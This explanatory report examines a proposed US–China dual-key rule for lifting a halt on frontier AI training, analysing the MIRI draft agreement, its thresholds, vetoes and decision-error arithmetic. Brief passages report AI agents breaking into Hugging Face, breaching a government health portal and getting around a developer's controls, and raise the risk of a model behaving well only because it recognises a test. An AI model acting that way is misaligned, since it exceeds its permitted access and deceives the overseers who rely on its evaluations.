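# United States–China dual-key consent for resuming frontier AI training

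## What is dual-key consent, and where do the two governments stand?

Dual-key consent is a proposed rule under which an international ban on the largest AI training runs could end only if the United States and China both agreed. No government is known to have adopted such a rule, and no such ban is known to be in force.

Suppose a ban on frontier AI training had been in force for two years, and American laboratories persuaded their government that they could now train a larger model safely. The US government proposes to let them, but the Chinese government studies the same evidence and refuses, or never answers. Under a dual-key rule, the ban would continue. It would also continue if China made the proposal and the United States refused.

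Frontier training means training AI models at or beyond the scale of the most capable existing ones. Scale is usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), the number of arithmetic steps in a training run. For a language model, this is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments in its training text). Training on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^23 FLOP for a model with 10 billion parameters and about 6.3 × 10^24 for one with 70 billion. A model agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025 sets a limit of 10^24 FLOP, which falls between the two.

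A halt is an international agreement that forbids training above a stated size. Resumption is any decision that lets forbidden training go ahead. If the parties raise the limit from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, that is resumption for every run between those figures, even though the halt still covers larger runs. An exception for one laboratory is also resumption.

The key-holders are the two governments whose consent the rule requires. Each has a veto, meaning it can block resumption by withholding consent. The default is what applies when they do not agree, and under a dual-key rule the default is that the halt continues. The effect of the two vetoes depends largely on this default, because it determines which side has to persuade the other.

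The phrase comes from nuclear weapons that the United States stationed in allied countries during the Cold War. Thor missiles in Britain, for example, could launch only after an American officer and a British officer had each turned a key, so either government could prevent a launch. The comparison with AI training is loose because the "key" would be a legal permission rather than a physical lock. A government with its own chips and data centres could break the agreement and begin a run without the other's consent.

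### Starting a halt, lifting it and approving one run

"Both governments must agree" is an incomplete description of a rule, because the effect of a disagreement depends on what the governments must agree to.

| Decision before the two governments | Both consent | Only one consents |
|---|---|---|
| Start a halt | The halt begins | There is no halt, and training stays legal |
| Lift a halt, under a dual-key rule | Training resumes | The halt continues |
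| Renew a halt that expires on a fixed date | The halt continues | The halt ends |
| Approve one training run during a halt | That run goes ahead | That run stays forbidden |

Under ordinary treaty practice, an agreement binds only the states that accept it, so any halt covering both countries would need both governments' consent to begin. A dual-key rule also requires both to consent before training resumes. A government that accepts the rule gives up its freedom to resume alone, at least for as long as it stays in the agreement.

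Dual-key consent differs from a halt that expires every year unless both governments renew it. Both arrangements require two signatures, but either government can keep a dual-key halt in place by refusing to sign, whereas the same refusal would let an expiring halt lapse. A government that fears frontier training would therefore much prefer dual-key consent, while one that fears being stuck with an outdated ban would prefer the expiring halt.

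Approving a single run is a narrower decision than lifting the whole halt. The key-holders would assess one laboratory, a specific quantity of FLOP and a specific set of safeguards, and a mistaken approval would release one model rather than many. But they would have to decide repeatedly, and each time one side might badly want to keep secret the technical details of the project it was asking the other to judge. Lifting the whole halt takes a broader judgment about whether the danger has passed, but it might not require anyone to disclose the plans for any particular model.

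### Why these two countries

On 20 November 2026 President Trump told reporters that the United States and China could build safeguards together for "super intelligence", or SI, his preferred name for AI. He described the two countries as the only leaders in AI, with the United States first and China second, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

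Measurements support the ranking but show a smaller lead than Trump does. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the capabilities of AI models, put the best American models about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones in 2026. Trump said in September that the lead was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people say two, according to CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He cited no measurement. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that the Chinese are "probably many years behind", but he was referring to China's effort to build its own chips, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A country can be years behind in making chips but only months behind in the models it trains on the chips it has.

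Neither the United States nor China can stop frontier AI training by restraining only its own companies, which is the practical case for beginning with these two governments. If the United States halted alone and Chinese laboratories kept their recent pace, they would match today's best American models in about seven months and then set the frontier themselves. That estimate is rough, because Chinese laboratories might slow down without American ones to learn from, and American export controls limit the chips they can buy. If China halted alone, the American frontier would advance much as before. The same reasoning would apply to a third country if its laboratories came as close to the frontier as China's.

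The gap also affects how each government would see a halt. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. A halt would take away much of China's chance to catch up. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seems to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. A Chinese official who agreed might see a halt as a way to make the American lead permanent, and might want the second key partly for that reason.

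### The official record in 2026

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Beijing in May. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the meeting covers Boeing aircraft, soybeans, rare earths, Iran and two new boards for trade and investment. It does not mention AI, but the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue between their governments on AI, as the South China Morning Post reported in *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*.

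The first session took place in September. It was part of the eighth round of the two countries' economic and trade consultations, a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the session, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China–US AI dialogue begins") from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (United Daily News). The officials who handle tariffs therefore also handle AI, which gives the subject senior attention but exposes the talks to whatever happens in the trade dispute.

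Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House fact sheet on the visit announced a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with another exchange by November. It also announced a communication channel for SI incidents; The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the wording. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, contains the same two commitments but uses the term "artificial intelligence".

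The two governments did not quite agree even on terminology. The White House reported that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", which stops short of adopting it, as Mint noted in *US-China AI hotline?*. The two accounts match closely on substance, so they are fairly good evidence that the governments agreed to talk and to tell each other when something goes wrong.

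The second commitment stems from a recent incident in which nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If such agents entered Chinese or American infrastructure, the affected government might mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that for a channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

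The two governments had not publicly settled such a threshold by the autumn. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the China–US AI dialogue in November discuss?"), Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, described what people close to the Chinese negotiators expected from the November round. The governments would try to define a major risk and a severe loss of control. They would also work out which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should follow if one side failed to report. The account also wanted the talks to bring in more countries. This agenda is unofficial and comes from one side. Still, any dual-key rule would need the definitions, because two governments can hardly agree that a danger has passed if they haven't agreed on what it is.

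A dual-key rule would first require a halt in training, and Trump has ruled out even a slowdown. On 26 September, the day Beijing published its account of the summit, he told reporters that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes". He also said he would "rather not integrate" with China on AI, CBS News reported, arguing that a country in the lead has no reason to open up its work. Beijing welcomed the dialogue and called for the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, as Yeni Şafak reported in *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

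Bessent set out the American aims more carefully on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The speech comes closer to a shared procedure for judging frontier models than any other American statement in the record. It is still far from shared consent, because the two governments could compare their testing methods and then each decide alone what to permit.

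#### Shenzhen and after

The leaders met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to the Chinese readout, they promised greater cooperation on AI and an action plan for a stable relationship. Washington had not published its own readout when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* appeared. In Xinhua's wording, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

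Human control is a broad phrase. A government could invoke it to support a halt, better testing, or a rule that an officer must approve every missile strike. The only specific content anyone has reported concerns military decisions. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions, and that "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He counted this among the trip's major achievements, as Lawder and Chiacu reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

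VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, and TechRadar pointed out that neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored. It also concerns the use of AI systems, so a country could honour it completely while training a model of any size.

Trump's own remarks that week were mixed. At the APEC summit, he said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, as quoted by VOA. Then, at the White House on 20 November, he took a new position, announcing that he and Xi were going to do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". Of his remarks, this one is the most favorable to dual-key consent, because it has only the two governments making rules together. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few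 results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be, when negotiations would begin or how the rules would apply in each country. With so little detail, the announcement could lead to a shared testing standard or to no agreement.

In the same weeks, the American government was addressing Chinese frontier training by tightening controls on chips, which did not involve Beijing's consent. TechRadar reported that the Commerce Department had added restrictions on Chinese organisations that rent advanced processors in data centres abroad, and at the 20 November press conference Trump said he wanted only "older chips" to reach China. Export controls slow only the other country's training, whereas a dual-key halt would bind both countries. To accept one, Washington would have to change its approach as well as make a new commitment.

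The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網. No published outcome is known. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The two governments have announced no halt to frontier AI training and no limit on the size of training runs, and neither has offered the other a veto over its laboratories. Specialists did not expect them to. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. McGuire thought the modest results of September might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. Some American politicians do want a halt. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November for Congress to pause advanced AI development and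 ban artificial superintelligence, VOA reported. But a national ban would not by itself require China's consent before training resumed.

### The pauses that companies made

Companies themselves paused some frontier training in 2026. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. The company wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had suspended its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after another agent got around its controls. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume once it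 was confident it had additional safeguards.

These pauses show that a laboratory can stop a large run and restart it, but they are weak models for a dual-key rule. The company that wanted to train also judged the danger and chose the restart date, and its competitors had not promised to wait. If a dual-key halt had covered the run that OpenAI restarted on 28 August, the company's confidence in its safeguards would not have been enough. OpenAI would have had to apply to restart the run, and the American government and then the Chinese government would have had to agree.

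## Which proposals would require both approvals?

Two governments that wanted a dual-key rule could start from an existing draft. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted fifteen articles for a halt led by the United States and China. This report calls their text the MIRI draft, after their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, which is much narrower than President Trump's use of the word. They concede that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist.

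### Two members, two vetoes

Article III creates two bodies. The Executive Council governs the agreement, and its initial members are the United States and China. The Coalition Technical Body employs the experts, who track chips, review training runs and propose changes to the limits. The Council appoints a Director-General to head the Technical Body for a four-year term, which the Council can renew once.

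All "proactive" decisions of the Council require consensus, and a proposed change fails without it. With two members, consensus means that both must agree. Either member alone can also veto any decision of the Technical Body. These clauses let either government block nearly everything the coalition does.

Article III doesn't define "proactive". The natural reading is a decision that changes something. On that reading, keeping the existing rules needs no vote, so the halt is the default once the agreement is in force.

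Scher and colleagues deliberately kept the Council small. They argue that any AI agreement needs these two countries, and that the rules will be easier to adapt if fewer parties must consent to each change. A council of two can adapt quickly, but only when both members agree. The membership could also grow, since MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement describes the Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" American and Chinese. A third member would also receive a veto, so training would then need three consents. Either founding member could prevent this, because changing the governance structure requires an amendment.

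The power to appoint the Director-General gives each government a less obvious way to obstruct. Article III has the Technical Body propose its changes "through the Director-General" and has no rule for a vacancy. If the two governments could not agree on a successor, the post might stay empty, and a government that wanted the halt to last might never need to vote against a higher limit, because nobody would be in office to propose one.

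### How large is a run that needs permission?

The draft forbids training above the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Training between the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP and the Strict Threshold needs approval, and anything smaller does not. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, which is further training of an existing model. Without this limit, a laboratory could take one of the large models built before the halt and keep improving it. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025.

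These figures are easier to grasp as time on a particular machine. The draft lets people keep up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia processor for AI, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs at most 990 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format that the draft uses as its yardstick, so sixteen perform about 1.58 × 10^16. Chips rarely reach full speed in training, because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. At an assumed 40% utilisation, the cluster manages about 6.3 × 10^15 operations a second:

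- 10^22 ÷ (6.3 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or about 18 days
- 10^24 ÷ (6.3 × 10^15) ≈ 160 million seconds, or about five years

At full utilisation, the same cluster would take 7.3 days and 730.7 days, according to Scher and colleagues. An 8-bit number format roughly doubles an H100's speed, which would cut the five years to two and a half. Even then, the owner of a small unmonitored cluster would need years to reach the forbidden scale. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach it in about seven hours at 40% utilisation, which is why the draft emphasises finding and monitoring large sites.

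The Monitored Threshold is low. By the usual formula, 10^22 FLOP is enough to train a model with 1 billion parameters on about 1.7 trillion tokens. MIRI notes that a 16-chip cluster is about what a well-funded university laboratory owns, so the approval rules would apply to academic researchers as well as the big companies.

Companies have already exceeded even the Strict Threshold. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10^25 by 2025. Under this draft, a laboratory would need the limits reopened just to repeat a past training run of this size.

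A fixed FLOP limit also becomes looser over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a run of 10^24 FLOP two years from now would match a run of 9 × 10^24 today. The draft restricts research into better training methods partly for this reason. To the extent that such research continued despite the restrictions, AI capabilities would advance during the halt without either government's consent.

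### Two signatures for each run

Suppose a laboratory in Shanghai wants to train a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half the Strict Threshold. Article IV requires the Chinese government to report the run to the Technical Body before it starts. The report must include all the training code and data and an estimate of the FLOP. The Technical Body's staff then examine the data under supervision.

Next, inspectors representing the United States and China go to the training facility and check that the code uses only methods on the AI Technique Whitelist, which the Technical Body maintains. Training can begin once both countries' inspectors have approved it in writing. Either side can withhold approval or demand changes. Article IV doesn't limit the grounds for a refusal or set a deadline for an answer.

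This is the clearest dual-key clause in the draft, and it covers training that the halt does not forbid. American and Chinese officials could each stop a medium-sized training run in the other's country. A medium-sized run in any other member state would also need approval from both.

Once a run is approved, the Technical Body can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities or behaviour. The pause lasts until the Technical Body considers it safe to proceed. A government that discovers a run above the limits has to stop it and report it, and the run may "resume" only with the Technical Body's approval. Article IV uses the word "resume" only here, for a single unauthorized run.

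### Three ways to resume training

The draft has no separate vote on whether to end the halt. Under Article XV the agreement lasts indefinitely. A member can withdraw, but the article has no procedure for ending the agreement when its work is done. Governments that wanted frontier training to resume would have to raise a threshold, authorise an exception or amend the text, and either key-holder could block any of these.

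#### Raising the threshold

The Technical Body tests models that laboratories have trained within the limits, and under Article XIII it uses the results to help decide whether the limits need to change. If it proposed raising the Strict Threshold from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, either government could keep the threshold at 10^24 by objecting.

Even if both governments accept the higher limit, a company needs written approval from both countries' inspectors before it can start a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, because the Monitored Threshold is still 10^22. Each government therefore has to approve twice, once for the limit and once for the company's own project. The company can also use only whitelisted techniques. If it needs a new training method, the Technical Body has to add the method to the whitelist, and either government can veto the addition.

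Raising the threshold would allow larger training runs, but it would not make superintelligence legal, because Article I forbids it at any scale. A laboratory that openly set out to build a superintelligent system would first need an amendment.

#### Authorising an exception

Article IV also lets the Technical Body authorise "carveouts" for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the Director-General considers safe. A carveout can permit a run above the Strict Threshold while the general ban stays in place. Any Council member can veto a carveout. The two inspectors would apparently also have to approve the run, since Article IV requires their approval for runs above the Monitored Threshold and makes no exception for carveouts.

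For runs between the two thresholds, a carveout can create a "presumption of approval" from the Technical Body. The text leaves open whether that presumption binds the American and Chinese inspectors. If it doesn't, the presumption has little effect, because an inspector can still refuse approval.

#### Amending the agreement

Article XIV allows the Council to amend any article, including Article I. The Council must send proposed amendments to all member states with an explanation, but an amendment takes effect as soon as the Council reaches consensus. The United States and China could therefore end the entire halt by agreeing to do so, but neither could end it alone. Other members may recommend amendments, which the Council can ignore. They may also attend a review conference every three years, but Article XIV gives the conference no power to change the limits.

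Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that major revisions require "substantial support from the parties". This is hard to reconcile with an article that requires the support of only two governments.

The parties could also end the halt under general treaty law. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026), a study of how such agreements might end, cites the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which allows states to terminate a treaty at any time if all the parties consent. But if dozens of states had joined, the United States and China would find it much easier to end the halt by amending the treaty than by getting every party's consent.

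### What if one government does not answer?

The MIRI draft is unclear about whether a higher threshold chosen by the Technical Body takes effect unless a government vetoes it, or only after both governments approve it. Any dual-key rule has to settle this.

Several passages support the veto reading. Article IV allows the Technical Body to "modify" the thresholds. Article XIV allows it to change definitions subject to the Council's veto, and a veto normally stops something that would otherwise happen. MIRI likewise says that the Technical Body updates the thresholds and that Council members can veto its decisions.

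Other passages point to prior approval. Article III says the Technical Body may "propose" changes, and the article requires consensus for proactive decisions. Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that relaxing the thresholds takes consensus among the Council's members. Article III also requires the Council's approval to keep an emergency change beyond thirty days, and it would be strange if an ordinary change could last indefinitely without any. The posts explaining the draft don't settle the matter, since MIRI elsewhere describes emergency changes as effective "for 30 days unless the Council objects" and omits the approval required afterward.

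A government that objects openly can keep the limit at 10^24 FLOP whether the rule requires both approvals or only allows a veto. The two rules differ when a government doesn't respond. Suppose the Technical Body announces a limit of 10^25 FLOP while a trade dispute has stopped contact between Washington and Beijing, and Beijing never responds. The halt continues if both governments must approve, but the limit rises if the change takes effect unless somebody vetoes it. The veto rule would therefore make resumption the default, whereas a dual-key rule keeps the halt in place until both governments agree to lift it.

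Article III also sets no deadline for a veto, so a government could object months after a higher limit had come into use. Its veto might stop further training, but the models companies had trained in the meantime would still exist.

The inspectors would limit the damage because they have to approve each run in writing, so a silent government would still block any run above the Monitored Threshold. But the Technical Body can modify that threshold too. If it raised both limits and neither government responded, the veto reading would allow large runs without any signatures.

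Negotiators could fix this with one sentence stating that a higher threshold takes effect only when every Council member approves it in writing. They would probably want to let the Technical Body lower a threshold more easily, because a mistaken reduction delays research, while a mistaken increase could lead to the release of a dangerous model.

### Who would judge that the danger has passed?

The provisions on thresholds, exceptions and amendments set no conditions for lifting the halt. Scher and colleagues discuss conditions in the paper around the agreement and describe the details as open to debate. They suggest four:

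- a strong field of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) with a record, over years, of solving its problems
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on the misuse and spread of AI
- a cautious AI development project under global monitoring

They add that world leaders might also want progress on unemployment, concentration of power and international instability.

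Scher and colleagues kept this list when they presented the proposal at a 2026 conference. They also cited a late 2025 statement in which tens of thousands of signatories called for prohibiting superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". Their own four conditions don't include public support, which would be hard to measure, especially in a country without competitive national elections.

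The four conditions are vague as legal tests. Nobody has specified how many years of success would count, or what share of researchers makes a consensus. The American and Chinese research communities might also reach different conclusions, and the draft doesn't appoint an independent judge to settle such disagreements. The Technical Body can supply test results, but the Council determines policy, so in practice each government would decide for itself whether the danger had passed. Either government could refuse to resume even if the world had met all four conditions, and the two could agree to resume before it had met any.

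Requiring a global project might give one government even more leverage. Finke notes that if the restrictions can end only after a particular state joins such a project, that state gains considerable influence over how long they last. China or the United States could then prolong the halt by staying out, without casting a veto.

Scher and colleagues outline a six-stage path to superintelligence, which they call a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. The governments exchange information, open secure channels and negotiate limits before the full agreement takes effect in the fourth stage. In the fifth stage, the world works on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous, and in the sixth it builds superintelligence safely. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 resembles one item from the second stage. The scenario includes no test for deciding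 when the fifth stage is over, which is the decision the two keys would control.

#### The dispute over an exit plan

People who broadly agree that AI development should slow down disagree about whether this is an exit plan. In an online discussion, supporters of a "controlled takeoff" objected that the MIRI draft lacks one. They would let developers keep building more capable models under close supervision, as long as people could control them, and would use those models to speed up safety research.

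A defender of the draft replied that it creates an international body with the power to change the rules. That body could let developers proceed once they produced convincing safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The defender thought it would be pointless to specify much more now, because the people making the decision would know more than anyone does today.

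One critic answered that a body that approved development in this way would be carrying out the controlled takeoff after all. The more serious objection was that the draft would slow the research needed to end the halt. Safety researchers learn from experiments on capable models and can use such models as assistants, so if a halt deprives them of better models, they may take far longer to produce a safety case. Another participant replied that researchers could ask the governing body for more computation, and that a panel of independent experts could check whether they needed it.

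The two sides mean partly different things by "exit plan". The draft has a procedure for changing the limits, as its defender claimed, but it lacks criteria that would oblige either government to use the procedure, and it restricts some of the work that might justify using it. The procedure may be enough if alignment research can go a long way with today's models, which is an unsettled scientific question. If the research requires larger models, an exit would depend almost entirely on carveouts, which either government can veto. Researchers would then need permission from both Washington and Beijing to run experiments whose results might persuade the two governments to change the limits.

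### A treaty draft without the two vetoes

MIRI's agreement developed from *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. The draft treaty contains the same limits of 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP as MIRI's later agreement but does not give the United States and China special control over them.

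A 15-member Executive Council would govern the treaty. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat, and the other ten would go to elected states from different regions. Each member would have one vote, so China and the United States would sit on the Council without the veto they have at the United Nations.

If the Council can't agree within 24 hours on a change to the thresholds, a majority of those present and voting decides. With all 15 members voting, eight could raise the limit over the objections of both Washington and Beijing. A quorum is ten members, so if only ten attended, six votes would be enough. Exceptions for particular activities require a two-thirds majority.

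A member state reports any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP within its jurisdiction to the treaty's agency, and the run may go ahead if the agency hasn't responded after 30 days. The agency can extend this period by giving notice that it needs longer. The MIRI draft requires written approval from two governments for the same run, so the run can't go ahead if either government doesn't respond.

Amendments are the exception to majority rule. Any member state, not only the United States or China, could defeat one by voting against it.

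Comparing the two texts also suggests how the MIRI draft's rule became unclear. The earlier treaty lets the technical staff change definitions "with a majority vote from the Executive Council", which means the Council votes first. The corresponding sentence in the MIRI draft replaces that vote with a Council veto. Scher and colleagues evidently meant to let each government stop a change, but they also removed the words that showed when a change takes effect.

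### A halt that ends unless governments extend it

Finke recommends a five-year halt. During the halt, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, which would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. The parties would then have to accept the conditions. If they couldn't agree after five years, they could extend the halt by two years or let it end.

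By default, "the parties" means all of them. Finke assumes that China and the NATO countries sign, so more than thirty governments would have to agree. In case unanimity looks unlikely, Finke allows for a designated subset whose agreement would be enough, but doesn't name its members. If the negotiators chose only the United States and China, both would have to approve the conditions, much as under the MIRI draft.

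| Decision | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the training limit | The US and China can each block it | Majority of a 15-member council | All parties, or a chosen subset, agree on conditions |
| Allow an exception | The US and China can each veto it | Two-thirds of the council | No separate rule |
| Approve a run of 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Written approval from both countries' inspectors | Approval by an agency, or 30 days' silence | No separate rule |
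| Amend the text | The US and China agree | No member state votes against | No separate rule |
| If governments fail to agree | The halt continues | The majority prevails on limits, but amendments fail | The halt ends unless they extend it |

Even if the United States and China were the chosen subset, Finke's plan would be a temporary halt rather than a dual-key rule. A government that wanted to train could reject the proposed conditions, refuse an extension and wait for the halt to expire at the end of the fifth year.

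The plan also places the veto earlier than the MIRI draft does. Finke describes the new organisation as the body that determines whether the world has satisfied the conditions. If the two governments accepted a set of conditions in the fifth year and the organisation found in the eighth that developers had met them, then on the most natural reading neither government could block the higher limit just because it had changed its mind. Each would have given its consent when it accepted the conditions. Under the MIRI draft, either government can refuse until training resumes.

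Finke developed this design after surveying eight arms control and environmental arrangements, among them the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement. None specified criteria for ending the whole arrangement because it had succeeded, though a halt on AI training would need them. Most of their exit provisions concern a state that wants to leave early.

The closest model was the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. Its parties didn't yet know which limits they needed, so they committed to research and left binding measures for later. For AI, Finke would set the limits first, because the technology moves fast, and the conditions for relaxing them later, once there was more evidence. The parties would have to approve those conditions because Finke expects some governments to worry more than others, and an organisation acting alone might write rules that were too lax or too strict.

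Finke acknowledges that a fixed term has weaknesses. The expiry date is easy to verify but gives no information about the danger. Developers who expected the halt to lapse could spend its final months preparing for a burst of training, and lobbyists would have a deadline to focus on. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might substantially reduce the risk compared with the present race, but they warn that it might not be enough.

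Finke also cites earlier proposals to limit frontier AI, including *International Agreements on AI Safety* by Scholefield and colleagues (2025). Whichever design governments chose, someone would have to turn a phrase like "sufficiently safe" into a test that gives a clear result.

One of Finke's examples is a condition requiring a capable model that resists every attempt to make it produce harmful output. In one experiment testing such resistance, paid testers attacked a protected system for 3,000 hours in total. They got harmful output in many cases, but none succeeded on all ten test tasks. The developers then opened the system to the public, and within five days several people had succeeded on all ten. A government could cite the paid testers' results to support resuming training or the public's results to support continuing the halt.

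## Would two vetoes produce sound decisions or deadlock?

Two governments that read the same test results and want only to avoid a disaster could still approve unsafe training or block safe training. A second veto makes wrongful approvals rarer but wrongful blocks more common.

### Two honest governments

Suppose each government wrongly approves unsafe training 20% of the time and wrongly blocks safe training 30% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often governments misjudge AI training. If their errors are independent, meaning that one government's mistake doesn't make the other more likely to make the same mistake, both approve unsafe training only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Both approve safe training 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so at least one wrongly blocks it 51% of the time.

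If the two governments always make the same mistakes, the second key changes nothing and the rates return to 20% and 30%. Real governments would probably fall somewhere in between.

| Who must approve | Unsafe training goes ahead | Safe training stays blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One government | 20% | 30% |
| Both, with independent errors | 4% | 51% |
| Both, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors | 12% | 40.5% |
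| Both, with identical errors | 20% | 30% |

Whether the second key is worth having depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. If the errors are independent, the second key lowers the rate of wrongful approvals by 16 percentage points and raises the rate of wrongful blocks by 21 points. If the training is as likely to be unsafe as safe, the second key is worth having when a wrongful approval would do more than about 1.3 times the harm of a wrongful block (21 ÷ 16). If the chance that the training is unsafe is only one in ten, a wrongful approval would have to do more than about 12 times the harm. Someone who thinks a wrongful approval could kill everyone will easily accept either ratio, but someone who expects at worst a damaging cyberattack, and thinks a blocked run could have led to new medicines, may not.

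Correlated errors reduce the second key's benefit and harm in the same proportion, so these ratios don't change.

Governments would also review the question more than once. They could correct a wrongful block at the next review, but a wrongful approval may be permanent. Over three reviews of unsafe training, the chance that both governments wrongly approve it in at least one review is about 11.5% (1 − 0.96³), compared with 49% under a single key. Over ten reviews, the chance with two keys rises to about a third. These figures assume that the reviews are independent. If the governments repeated the same test every year, later reviews would add little risk, but they would also do little to correct a wrongful block.

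If training is safe, fresh reviews would usually end a deadlock. Two honest governments would have about a 13% chance of still blocking it after three reviews. They would need an average of two reviews before both approved, compared with 1.4 for a single government. If reviews were annual, the second key would add about seven months.

Honest mistakes would therefore cause some delay but seldom a lasting deadlock. A lasting deadlock would require a problem that persists from one review to the next, such as a disagreement about the evidence or a conflict of interests.

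### How independent would their judgments be?

The 4% figure assumes that the two governments' judgments are independent, but they would share much of their evidence. Under the MIRI draft, the Technical Body gives both governments its information about each declared training run. If the laboratory had left something out of that information, or if a model behaved well only because it could recognise a test, the evidence would mislead both governments.

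The two governments might also share their tests. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, recommends that the two countries exchange methods of testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade its human operator. This makes obvious sense for his purpose, which is to help each country get better at building AI safely whatever the other does. Under a dual-key rule, which he isn't proposing, shared tests could also lead both governments to make the same errors. Suppose shared tests halved both of each government's error rates but made the two governments' errors identical. They would wrongly block safe training only 15% of the time instead of 51%, but they would approve unsafe training 10% of the time, compared with 4% using poorer but independent tests. The two governments could get some of the benefits of both better tests and independent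 ones by sharing their general methods and incident reports while each kept some of its test questions secret.

Shared blind spots are harder to remove. Researchers in both countries read the same papers and train similar models. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can be certain how a model would act in situations unlike its training. If they are right, an American team and a Chinese team could work independently and both miss the same hidden tendency. Requiring both countries' consent would probably be more useful for catching a botched hacking test than a mistake the whole field is making.

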